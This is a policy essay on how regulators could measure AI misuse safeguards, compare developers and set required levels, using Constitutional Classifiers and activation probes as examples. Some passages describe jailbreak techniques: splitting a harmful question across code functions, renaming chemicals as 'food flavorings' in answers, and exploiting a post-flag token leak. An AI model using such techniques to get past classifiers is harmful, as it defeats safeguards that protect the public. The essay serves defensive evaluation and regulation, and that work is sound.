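The underlying model's capability also affects what a safeguard's score means. A weak model may answer a question about pathogens but get the chemistry wrong, and many tests count this as a break even though the answer is useless. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers they obtained were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model less competent, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss of competence disappears as models improve. The same attack success rate is therefore more worrying for a more capable model.

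Testers also disagree about what counts as success. FAR.AI checked its automated graders against human judgments. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successful but missed about 24 percent of the successful ones, with miss rates of 33 percent in biology and 11 percent in cyber. A model could therefore look safer in biology than in cyber partly because the graders missed more of the successful biology attacks. The errors matter less for comparing developers, since the miss rates for Google's and xAI's models were similar, though the sample contained almost no successful attacks on Claude or GPT models to check.

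Franco (2026) used a stricter count in a study of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He tried four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least two of three AI judges confirmed it. This removes many false alarms, but a model could score better in his test than in one with a single lenient judge without being any safer.

### What the published comparisons show

Scores from one tester are much easier to compare. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, published results for eight developers' models on a Stanford benchmark, with 1 as the highest possible score. Four of the eight are shown here:

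| Type of risk | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Content safety | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Societal | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Legal and rights-related | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

GPT-5 has the highest average score, but Claude matched or beat it on three of the four types of risk. A regulator that gave less weight to system and operational risks could rank Claude first from the same scores.

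The order below the top two is much clearer. Gemini is well behind them and Grok is well behind Gemini, whichever type of risk counts most. FAR.AI found the same order in July 2026, with Claude and GPT tied at the top, using newer models, different requests and deliberate attacks. Two tests are not many, but these were different enough that their agreement is probably not a coincidence.

Even so, a developer's overall position can hide changes in particular fields. Timm and colleagues also attacked Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. In biology, they made ten universal jailbreaks by hand that worked against Grok 4.3 and none that worked against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, they had about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more. In that test, xAI had improved its protection against biological misuse but not its safeguards as a whole, so a BAT rule would probably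 need a separate reference level for each field.

Other comparisons are broader. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes tests of seven models, including image generators, under one protocol in 18 languages. Testing this broadly could catch safeguards that work in English but fail in Swahili, though it leaves less effort for probing each model deeply.

Today's tests are probably good enough for a rule that requires developers with weaker safeguards to reach a level several leading developers already meet, but they aren't good enough for a rule that requires everyone to match the single best developer. The top models score too close together, and their order depends on how the results are weighted.

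### What a common protocol would need

A regulator could reduce most of these problems by setting the test conditions in advance. Its testers would use the product that ordinary customers get, with every safeguard switched on, and would test any version for vetted customers separately. In each field, they would test every developer's product with the same secret set of attacks and the same harmless requests, written by people who work in that field. They would replace some of the attacks and requests each round so that developers couldn't train their models to recognise them.

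Fixed attacks would find the weaknesses that take little effort to find, and expert teams could then look for those that take more. Each team would get the same number of hours, the same information about the defences and the same access to every model. Teams should attack the models in random order, because what they learn from the first will help them with the next. People would check a sample of the grades without knowing which developer's model had produced each answer.

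Several teams would have to attack each model. Suppose five teams work for up to 40 hours each. Against one model, four teams succeed after 3, 6, 9 and 20 hours and the fifth fails. Against another, four succeed after 5, 8, 12 and 15 hours and the fifth fails. The middle result is 9 hours for the first model and 12 for the second, but the times overlap too much to call the second one better. With only one team per model, the regulator might have seen 20 hours for the first and 5 for the second, and concluded that the first was better. EPA had similar trouble when it had only a few measurements of its best performers.

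Testers should also try to measure how much dangerous help gets through, since some of a jailbroken model's answers are useless. They could compare its answers with those of a version that has no safeguards. The UK institute makes a similar comparison when it judges whether a jailbreak is strong. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the unprotected version, so this part of the protocol would probably need legal backing.

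### An unfinished scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 led to an attempt to standardise part of this work. Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. When Anthropic announced on June 30 that the dispute was over, it called for a shared standard, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic had published an early draft by July 4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

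The draft covers only cybersecurity and rates a jailbreak on four points:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Anthropic adds the scores to get a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

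Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. This scoring makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but it is awkward for ranking safeguards. If C's poorly protected model already gives hackers the same help, a break of A's safeguards adds little and gets a low score, so A's rating would depend partly on how well C protects its model.

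The scale also rates individual jailbreaks, not the defences they get past. A regulator could still use it to give more weight to a jailbreak that opens up a whole field than to one that exposes a single minor flaw. An attack success rate, by contrast, weights every harmful answer on the test equally.

The draft drew on feedback from the US government, but officials have published little of their own work. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading AI models in August 2026 but decided not to release it. So outsiders can't tell whether the framework includes a scale for jailbreaks.

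In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. He compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. The proposal probably grew out of work by Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, since all four belong to the Forum and the proposed criteria closely resemble those in the July draft. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted either version.

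## Who would decide which safeguards set the standard?

As of late 2026, no public body has clear legal power to declare one developer's misuse safeguards the best and order the others to match them. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having that power, though the UK AI Security Institute probably has the most relevant knowledge. It would probably work best for a regulator to decide which safeguards set the standard and a separate government body to test them, with developers supplying evidence but having no vote.

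Identifying the developer with the most effective safeguards is mostly a technical task, which involves running the common test and understanding why developer A's safeguards let through 2 percent of attacks while C's let through 40. Deciding that C must get down to 4 percent within a year is a political task, because someone has to judge whether reducing the danger to the public justifies C's costs and its users' frustration.

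A good decision-maker would understand the technology, have access to confidential details of the safeguards, be independent of the developers and act before the models in question are obsolete. No candidate does well on all four criteria. The ratings below are rough, and more funding could change several of them.

| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Access to confidential detail | Independence from developers | Speed |
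|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and its scientific panel | Moderate, with outside experts to call on | Can compel it | High | Untested, probably months |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | Needs developers' consent | Fairly high, but it depends on their goodwill | Weeks |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Fairly high | Needs developers' consent | Fairly high, but exposed to politics | Weeks |
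| Expert exchange on the Seville model | High, much of it from companies | Partial | Mixed | Years |
| Frontier Model Forum | High | Whatever members choose to share | Low | Fast if members agree |
| Private auditors | Uneven | Set by contract or law | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Weeks or months |
| Courts | Low, so they rely on expert witnesses | Can compel it during a lawsuit | High | Years |
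| Developers | Highest | Full for their own safeguards, little for rivals' | None | Fast |

### A regulator with legal powers

The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models for the European Commission, can examine a model without the developer's permission. The Act also creates a scientific panel of experts who are independent of the companies the Office regulates. The panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations.

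The Office still depends on the companies for many of its definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers largely decide what counts as relevant evidence and how to describe it. In her example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during testing, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task but wouldn't. That choice is cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could make the opposite choice and report lower capabilities for a similar model.

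Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards while the technology is changing this fast. She wants the Office to keep a public list of the points where developers make judgment calls, and to require each developer to record what it decided and why. For a BAT rule, the list would show whether A and B had counted successful attacks in the same way before anyone ranked them. It wouldn't produce a ranking, because she would leave the choices to the developers.

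The United States has no regulator with comparable powers over AI. ARI makes the fullest case for creating one, or for dividing the work among existing agencies. Under its blueprint, developers would have "real input" into the standards but would not write them. The regulator would also use government technical analysis, independent research and its own examiners' findings, rather than simply averaging current industry practice.

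ARI treats checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework as a technical job that the government could eventually share with private firms. But the government would never delegate the decision about whether the framework is good enough, which ARI considers a public one. Choosing the safeguards that set the standard is the same kind of decision. A permanent team would examine each developer's practices to keep the government's knowledge current, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

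Standards updated only on a regular cycle could still lag behind a sudden danger. ARI would therefore let named senior officials order specific mitigations, or recall a model, for 72 hours. The order would then lapse unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This emergency power would speed up the response to a crisis, but it wouldn't help the regulator decide whose classifier is best.

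Two parliamentary committees want stronger public authority in Britain, though neither proposal is law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, concludes that decisions about acceptable risks and the safeguards they require "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of power to obtain a model, independently verify a company's safety claims or halt a release. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain.

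### A government testing body

The UK AI Security Institute has more experience of breaking safeguards than most regulators could gain in several years. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with recruiting leading specialists for less than they could earn in industry. But it can't compel a company to hand over a model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute had no legal remedy.

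The developer with the best safeguards could stop its results from becoming the standard by keeping the testers out, which is a serious weakness for a BAT rule. A British law requiring access would help, though the Commons committee points out that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could probably make access a condition of selling in the country, but a company might then delay its British release.

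The institute's role is growing anyway. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced on November 30 that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has asked companies to work with it on the standards. The government also promised another £500 million, split between testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

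The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements and has no power to set binding rules. ARI would keep it as a technical adviser to the regulator. One advantage of this separation is that developers may be more willing to show unfinished defences to testers who can't fine them.

Testing bodies can work within weeks, but government as a whole is slower. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, told The Star that she loses sleep over "the relative speed of the technology" compared with the institutions that have to respond (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

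### The American review with unpublished criteria

The United States has a faster process that gives the public almost no information. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order set up a government-managed review before release and classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), that measure how capable a model is at cyberattacks (see the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer first releases the model to approved partners.

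The review is formally voluntary. The order rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. Developers have reason to doubt that they can safely refuse review, because ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different mechanism to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

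Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 1. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that the lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

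The review would be a poor basis for a BAT rule. Its benchmarks measure what a model can do, so a high score shows that the model needs good safeguards, but not whether it has them. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities. Both problems would remain even if the White House published everything. Keeping the standard secret also prevents it from working as a ratchet, because developers can't plan to reach a level they don't know.

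The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the review because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects more broadly that the order relies on wide executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. A developer would have few ways to challenge a bad decision.

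### Expert groups, industry bodies and auditors

Nobody appears to have proposed a standing expert exchange for AI safeguards like the EU's in Seville, but the drafting of the EU Code of Practice was fairly similar. Independent experts wrote the text after consulting hundreds of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, and held separate workshops with the model providers. A permanent version could compare evidence from every developer and record disagreements. It would need a much shorter timetable than the European pollution reviews, and a scope narrow enough that one reluctant company couldn't delay everything else.

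The Frontier Model Forum could move faster. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Supporters of self-regulation, such as Londono at the Cato Institute, would presumably prefer a body like this to a new agency. But the Forum has no power over companies that don't join or that ignore its advice, and its members have little reason to adopt a standard that most of them would fail. Its technical proposals, including the November scale for rating jailbreaks, are more useful as evidence for a regulator than as final decisions.

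The FRONTIER Act would give private auditors a legal role, mainly to check whether a developer follows its own framework. ARI thinks no healthy market for this work exists yet, so its plan starts with the government doing every examination. Later, each developer would also choose an accredited auditor for each type of risk, and eventually the government would assign a second auditor. The government would keep doing some examinations, partly so it could tell when an auditor had done a bad job. Auditors could report what they learned to the regulator, but they would have no say in the standard.

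### Courts and the developers themselves

A court can order a developer to produce internal documents and can hear experts from both sides, and its judges don't depend on the industry. But a negligence case usually comes only after an injury, and a 2030 ruling on a 2027 model would be of little use in identifying the best safeguards available in 2030. The Commons committee treats liability as one of several remedies the country needs, alongside powers that apply before release.

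Developers know their own safeguards best, and California's SB 53 relies on that knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. The report argues that officials may lock in bad policies if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible start. It also accepts that California will need stronger testing and outside checks.

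That is a reasonable argument for learning before regulating, but it doesn't establish which developer is ahead. If A and C both describe their safeguards honestly, California can confirm both descriptions and still leave C at 40 percent. The disclosures would still help a regulator that later had to compare them.

### Who needs to know what?

Whoever decides has to know how A reached 2 percent, because the score alone can't show whether A's method passes the feasibility test. A might have trained a classifier on records of real attacks that only a company with millions of users could collect, in which case C may have no affordable way to copy it. Or A might vet its biology customers more carefully, which C could start doing within months.

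B and C need enough information to match the result. Attackers would like much of the same information, especially the kinds of disguised request that A's classifier misses. The regulator can ease this conflict by separating the types of information:

| Information | Who needs it | Danger if attackers get it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of attacks and false refusal rate | Everyone | Small, though it shows which products are weak |
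| General design, such as a classifier that reads activations | Regulator and rivals | Usually small, since much of it is already public |
| Training data, thresholds and tuning | Regulator; perhaps rivals under licence | Considerable |
| Attacks that still work | Testers, the regulator and any developer with the same flaw | Severe until the developer fixes them |

Companies can share the sensitive parts with government. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given the British and American testing bodies prototype safeguards and internal documents about them. The testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign part of its defences. Anthropic cooperated voluntarily, though, and might share less with a body that could use the results to set legal requirements.

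Pollution law has useful precedents for deciding what to publish. Under the Clean Water Act, a company can keep its manufacturing process secret but not the data on what it discharges. The EU's revised industrial emissions law lets officials and environmental groups see commercially sensitive data if they sign confidentiality agreements, but doesn't give competing companies access.

An AI regulator could do something similar by publishing a performance level instead of a method. It might require every developer to let through no more than 4 percent of biology attacks while refusing no more than 3 percent of harmless biology requests. A would keep its method, and C could choose another. Attackers already assume that some attacks work, and the published level would confirm this without revealing which ones.

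C may know the target but not how to reach it, and unlike a power company that needs a scrubber, it may have no supplier to buy from. The regulator may therefore also have to publish a general description of the method, or arrange for A to license the details.

C also can't easily dispute a limit if the evidence behind it is in A's confidential file. Courts sometimes handle trade secrets by letting a company's outside lawyers and experts see documents that its own staff can't. This would protect A's secrets and give C a fair hearing, but it would be expensive, and the model could be replaced during the several months of argument.

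Another problem is that the regulator has to keep the test attacks secret, so C can't tell whether its latest improvement is enough. A practice set of similar attacks would help, though C might then get better at stopping those attacks and few others. A simple success rate doesn't suit account monitoring, so the regulator would have to measure how quickly monitoring stops a user or directly require companies to monitor accounts.

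The American review goes further by keeping the criteria secret. There is a good case for hiding the test questions, but the case for hiding the rules for passing is much weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares this with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. Publishing a cyber threshold might reveal something about which capabilities worry the NSA, but publishing a limit on safeguard failures would reveal much less.

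### Keeping the standard from serving its subjects

Each developer gains if the regulator defines "best" to suit its own method. Because the cap on false refusals can decide whether A or B leads, A could argue for a looser cap, perhaps sincerely, and secure the lead before anyone ran a test. A company that sells access only through its own servers would gain from a rule requiring output classifiers, which developers of open-weight models can't keep switched on. The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that open and closed developers were each seeking rules that would benefit them.

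Companies in other industries have manipulated safety standards this way. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and the proposal lost by 394 to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability against the largest steel-pipe maker. In an earlier case, an executive of a leading boiler-parts company sat on an engineering society's safety committee and helped produce an official letter suggesting that a rival's product was dangerous. The Court held the society liable in 1982.

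Developers can also gain influence through ordinary career moves, without anyone planning it. A contributor to the Carnegie report has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't show that the report was biased, but they do show how few people have the relevant expertise and how many of them developers hire. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, raised a more direct concern in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister. She objected that the chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to keep both positions, which she called a clear conflict of interest.

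ARI proposes several protections for the checking stage. Developers would pay auditors through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could get more than a fixed share of its revenue from one developer. Auditors and government examiners would rotate, and rules would limit their moves to and from the companies they examine. If two assessments of the same developer differed markedly, that would trigger a review.

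The revenue limit could be hard to apply in such a small market. With a limit of 25 percent, an auditor that did no other work would need at least four developers as clients, but the blueprint covers only a handful. Almost every auditor would then know almost every developer's secrets. ARI seems to expect this difficulty, since it would adjust the limit to the size of the market.

These protections matter less when the regulator decides what "best" means, because auditors have no vote on that decision. The regulator could reduce the developers' influence by fixing the measure, the cap on false refusals and the weight of each field before the tests begin. Developers would still guess which choices favoured them, but they couldn't get the rules changed after seeing the scores. The regulator should also publish who lobbied for what and why it chose the final measure.

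Limits on moving between government and industry, such as a two-year ban on joining a developer, would make it harder for former officials to profit from inside knowledge. But they would also make government jobs less attractive to specialists who can already earn more elsewhere. A regulator that can't recruit these specialists will rely on the developers to explain how the safeguards work.

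## How would a better classifier or training method raise other developers' obligations?

A regulator should require all developers to adopt a better safeguard only after outside testers have confirmed that it works and the regulator has evidence that other developers can afford and build it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test case because the company described one version in January 2025 and a much cheaper successor in January 2026. The 2025 version would probably have failed a feasibility test for many developers. The 2026 version costs so little to run that the main remaining obstacle is building it.

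### How the two versions work

The 2025 version uses one classifier to read the user's messages and another to read the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how both were trained from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. The list might allow questions about the properties of household chemicals but not about purifying restricted ones. A model with no safety training wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The team then produced more by translating these, paraphrasing them and disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks. The output classifier updates its estimate of harm with every token (a word or part of a word) and cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold.

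Attackers learned to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful question across several functions in computer code, so that no single part looks dangerous. Other attackers told the model to call chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. A classifier that saw only the answer had little evidence that it was harmful.

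The 2026 version therefore judges the question and the answer together, in two stages. A probe, which is a very small detector, reads the model's activations while the model writes. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, which takes roughly 20,000 times less computation than running even a small separate model. If the probe's score is high enough, the system calls in a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

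final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, so the more compute-intensive classifier did not have to run on the rest. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses only some computing time. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two separate classifiers do.

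### What would count as a demonstration?

These are the headline results for each version:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.4% of automated jailbreaks, against 86% without classifiers | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by human testers |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

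The attack results measure different things, so they can't show how much safer the 2026 version is. Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they also had people attack a rebuilt version of the older design. They counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack got harmful detail on more than five of eight test questions. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the new design were no better, testers would have found three or four on average, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The new design is probably more robust, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

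The evidence for savings in computing power is much firmer, since the new design needed only 3.5 percent as much as the older one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, but that compares the new design with the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent. The drop is about a third when the new design is compared with the rebuilt older design, which refused 0.073 percent of traffic.

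The January 2025 paper gave regulators no single system that was both practical and proven against human attackers. Its prototype withstood 183 active testers for more than 3,000 hours, and none of them got answers to all ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. The practical version had been tested only against automated attacks, 4.4 percent of which succeeded, and it covered only chemical weapons.

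Anthropic then invited the public to attack a classifier-protected model in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system held for five days against 339 people. Four then got past the classifiers on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attackers got quicker feedback than a criminal would, and Anthropic didn't patch the classifiers during the trial. Both conditions made the trial harder on the system than ordinary use, but the result still shows why a regulator shouldn't set a reference level from a company's first set of results.

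### Who checks the result?

Anthropic designed and graded most of these tests itself, which is normal for research, but the result would become a legal limit for its competitors. Two incidents show what an outside check might add. In the 2025 programme, one tester's apparent universal jailbreak came from a flaw in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A tester who examined only the classifier would have missed the flaw. While Anthropic was developing the 2026 version, participants in its bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate design with two stages but no probe. Experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

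Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American testing institutes and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but don't report those results separately. The closest thing to an independent published check came in July 2026, when FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI tested all of Fable 5's safeguards at once, so its result is weak evidence of how much the classifiers contributed. This limitation is serious if the rule requires this kind of classifier, but irrelevant if it sets a level of performance.

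### Why the fall in cost matters so much

Suppose developer C spends $100 million a year running its models. Classifiers with the 2025 overhead would add $23.7 million to that, while those with the 2026 overhead would add about $1 million. If C sells a cheap model at a thin margin, it could plausibly argue that paying an extra $23.7 million would drive it out of business, but it would struggle to argue the same about $1 million.

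Robustness affects how high a regulator would like to set the limit, while cost affects how high it can set the limit for firms other than the leader. Because the 2026 version cost less than the 2025 one, it would have justified a stricter duty for those firms even if it had been no more robust. A regulator that watched only for record robustness would have missed the reduction in cost, which was the more useful advance.

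Refusing honest users is also harmful, and a leading developer may later change how often its product does so. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent, though it still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A regulator that measured Fable 5 in July would have based every developer's duty on a setting that Anthropic abandoned a few weeks later. FAR.AI's July tests also can't show how Fable 5 would perform in biology after the change. The regulator should probably wait until a product's refusal rate has been steady for a few months, or test the product again before the limit takes effect.

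A feasibility test should measure the extra computing a safeguard needs per answer, including any added machines, because the slowdown alone can mislead. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report that their probe slowed a model's output by only 0.6 percent with 64 people using it at once. But the probe had its own processor alongside the four that ran the model, so output per processor fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the four instead, output fell by 4.8 percent, which was a larger slowdown but a more efficient use of the hardware.

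### Can another developer build it?

A developer can't simply copy Anthropic's probe, because a probe is trained on the activations of one particular model. A licence to use the finished probe would be worthless to C, but the training data and the constitution behind it would be valuable. A classifier that reads text is easier to transfer because it can in principle protect any model, but it costs more to run.

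*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built by Google, in which probes check for cyberattack requests and pass uncertain cases to a larger model. When the larger model handled about 8 percent of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margin of error was wide. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team had to develop new probe designs. The team's techniques also did little against attackers who adapted to the defence. Google published this work in the same month as Anthropic's 2026 paper, so it wasn't based on that paper. Both companies drew on earlier research, including *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), which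 found that a probe could match the performance of a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the protected model.

Google is not a typical follower, so Reflection AI, a newer company, is a fairer test. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a cyber probe for the company's Beam model and published the results in November 2026, ten months after Anthropic's paper. Their paper has five authors, compared with 29 for Anthropic's. Author counts are a crude measure of staff, but they suggest that a small team can do this work.

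The probe did well in some tests. When the team replayed attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had made on Beam without the probe, the attack success rate fell from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent, counting every flagged attack as blocked. On a separate set of long conversations, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for a general-purpose model that read the text.

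These figures come from a fairly sensitive setting, which flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless conversations in the main test, many of them chosen to be difficult. It flagged 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions. At a less sensitive setting, which flagged about 1 percent of the difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 65 percent of harmful passages. Anthropic's system refuses 0.05 percent of all its traffic, but it covers weapons rather than hacking, and harmful hacking requests look much more like legitimate work. The two companies' results therefore show that Reflection AI built the same kind of safeguard and got useful protection from it, but not how far behind Anthropic it is.

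Data may be harder for a follower to obtain than staff. Anthropic generated most of its 2025 training data from the constitution and paid contractors for harmless examples, so a company with few users could do the same. But Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers became more robust with more data and larger underlying models. Reflection AI trained its probe on more than a million labelled passages, and performance was still improving at that point. Just over half of the conversations came from deployed products, and these were harder to judge. The probe wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of harmless conversations from deployment, compared with 2.5 percent of the harmless ones the team had generated itself. A developer without many customers would have few deployment conversations to train on.

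A developer could buy some help. Reflection AI got part of its data from Gray Swan and Handshake. Alfano and colleagues also cite work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on cyber monitors for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If more companies offer such services, developers will be able to buy AI safeguards from specialists, as utilities could buy scrubbers. The feasibility test would then be much easier to pass.

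Some newer safeguards may transfer less well between developers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after it responds. On Fable 5, this method flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. The monitor improves as the model improves, so a developer with a weaker model would get a weaker monitor. This is another reason to set a required level of performance and let each developer choose how to meet it.

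### From the leader's result to a required level

Suppose that five invented developers, P, Q, R, S and T, have all submitted their products to the same expert testers. The testers need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak for P's model, 12 for Q's, 10 for R's, 6 for S's and 1 for T's. The regulator can turn these results into very different duties:

| Reference level | Hours required | Developers that already comply |
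|---|---|---|
| Match the best | 40 | P |
| Average of the best five | 13.8 | P |
| Median | 10 | P, Q and R |

The US air-pollution formula for small industries uses the average of the best five plants. This makes sense in an industry with 25 plants, where the best five are the top fifth. With only five developers, it is the average of the whole industry. If two more developers joined at 1 hour each, the best-five average would stay at 13.8 hours and the average of all seven would be about 10, which is still fairly close.

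This average is still too strict for Q, the second-best developer, because P's result pulls it up. If P improved from 40 hours to 100, the required level would rise from 13.8 to 25.8, although nobody had shown that Q or R could do any better. Progress by a laggard would also raise the requirement for everyone else. If T improved from 1 hour to 6, the level would rise from 13.8 to 14.8. And if the testers stopped after 40 hours without breaking P's model, the regulator wouldn't know P's true result and couldn't calculate the average.

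The median avoids these problems. It would stay at 10 hours however well P did, so it wouldn't matter that P's exact figure was unknown. But it wouldn't keep raising the standard. Once S and T had improved to 10 hours, the results would be 40, 12, 10, 10 and 10, and the median would still be 10. The rule would then require no further improvement until a developer in the middle chose to improve.

A better choice might be the highest level that at least two unrelated developers have reached, which is 12 hours here. If Q later reached 30, the level would rise to 30. A second developer's success is also direct evidence that the leader's result doesn't depend on something only the leader has, so the formula includes part of the feasibility test. But P could stay far ahead for years without raising the level. To address that, the regulator could review P's method whenever the gap became large,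 and raise the level if it found that others could use the method.

Expert times vary so much between teams that a gap between 10 and 12 hours may not reflect a real difference in safeguards. With a limit of 12 hours, R could fail by chance and pass a month later with the same safeguards. The regulator would need to use several teams and set the limit somewhat below the reference level, perhaps at 9 or 10 hours, to allow for this variation, as EPA does with its variability factors.

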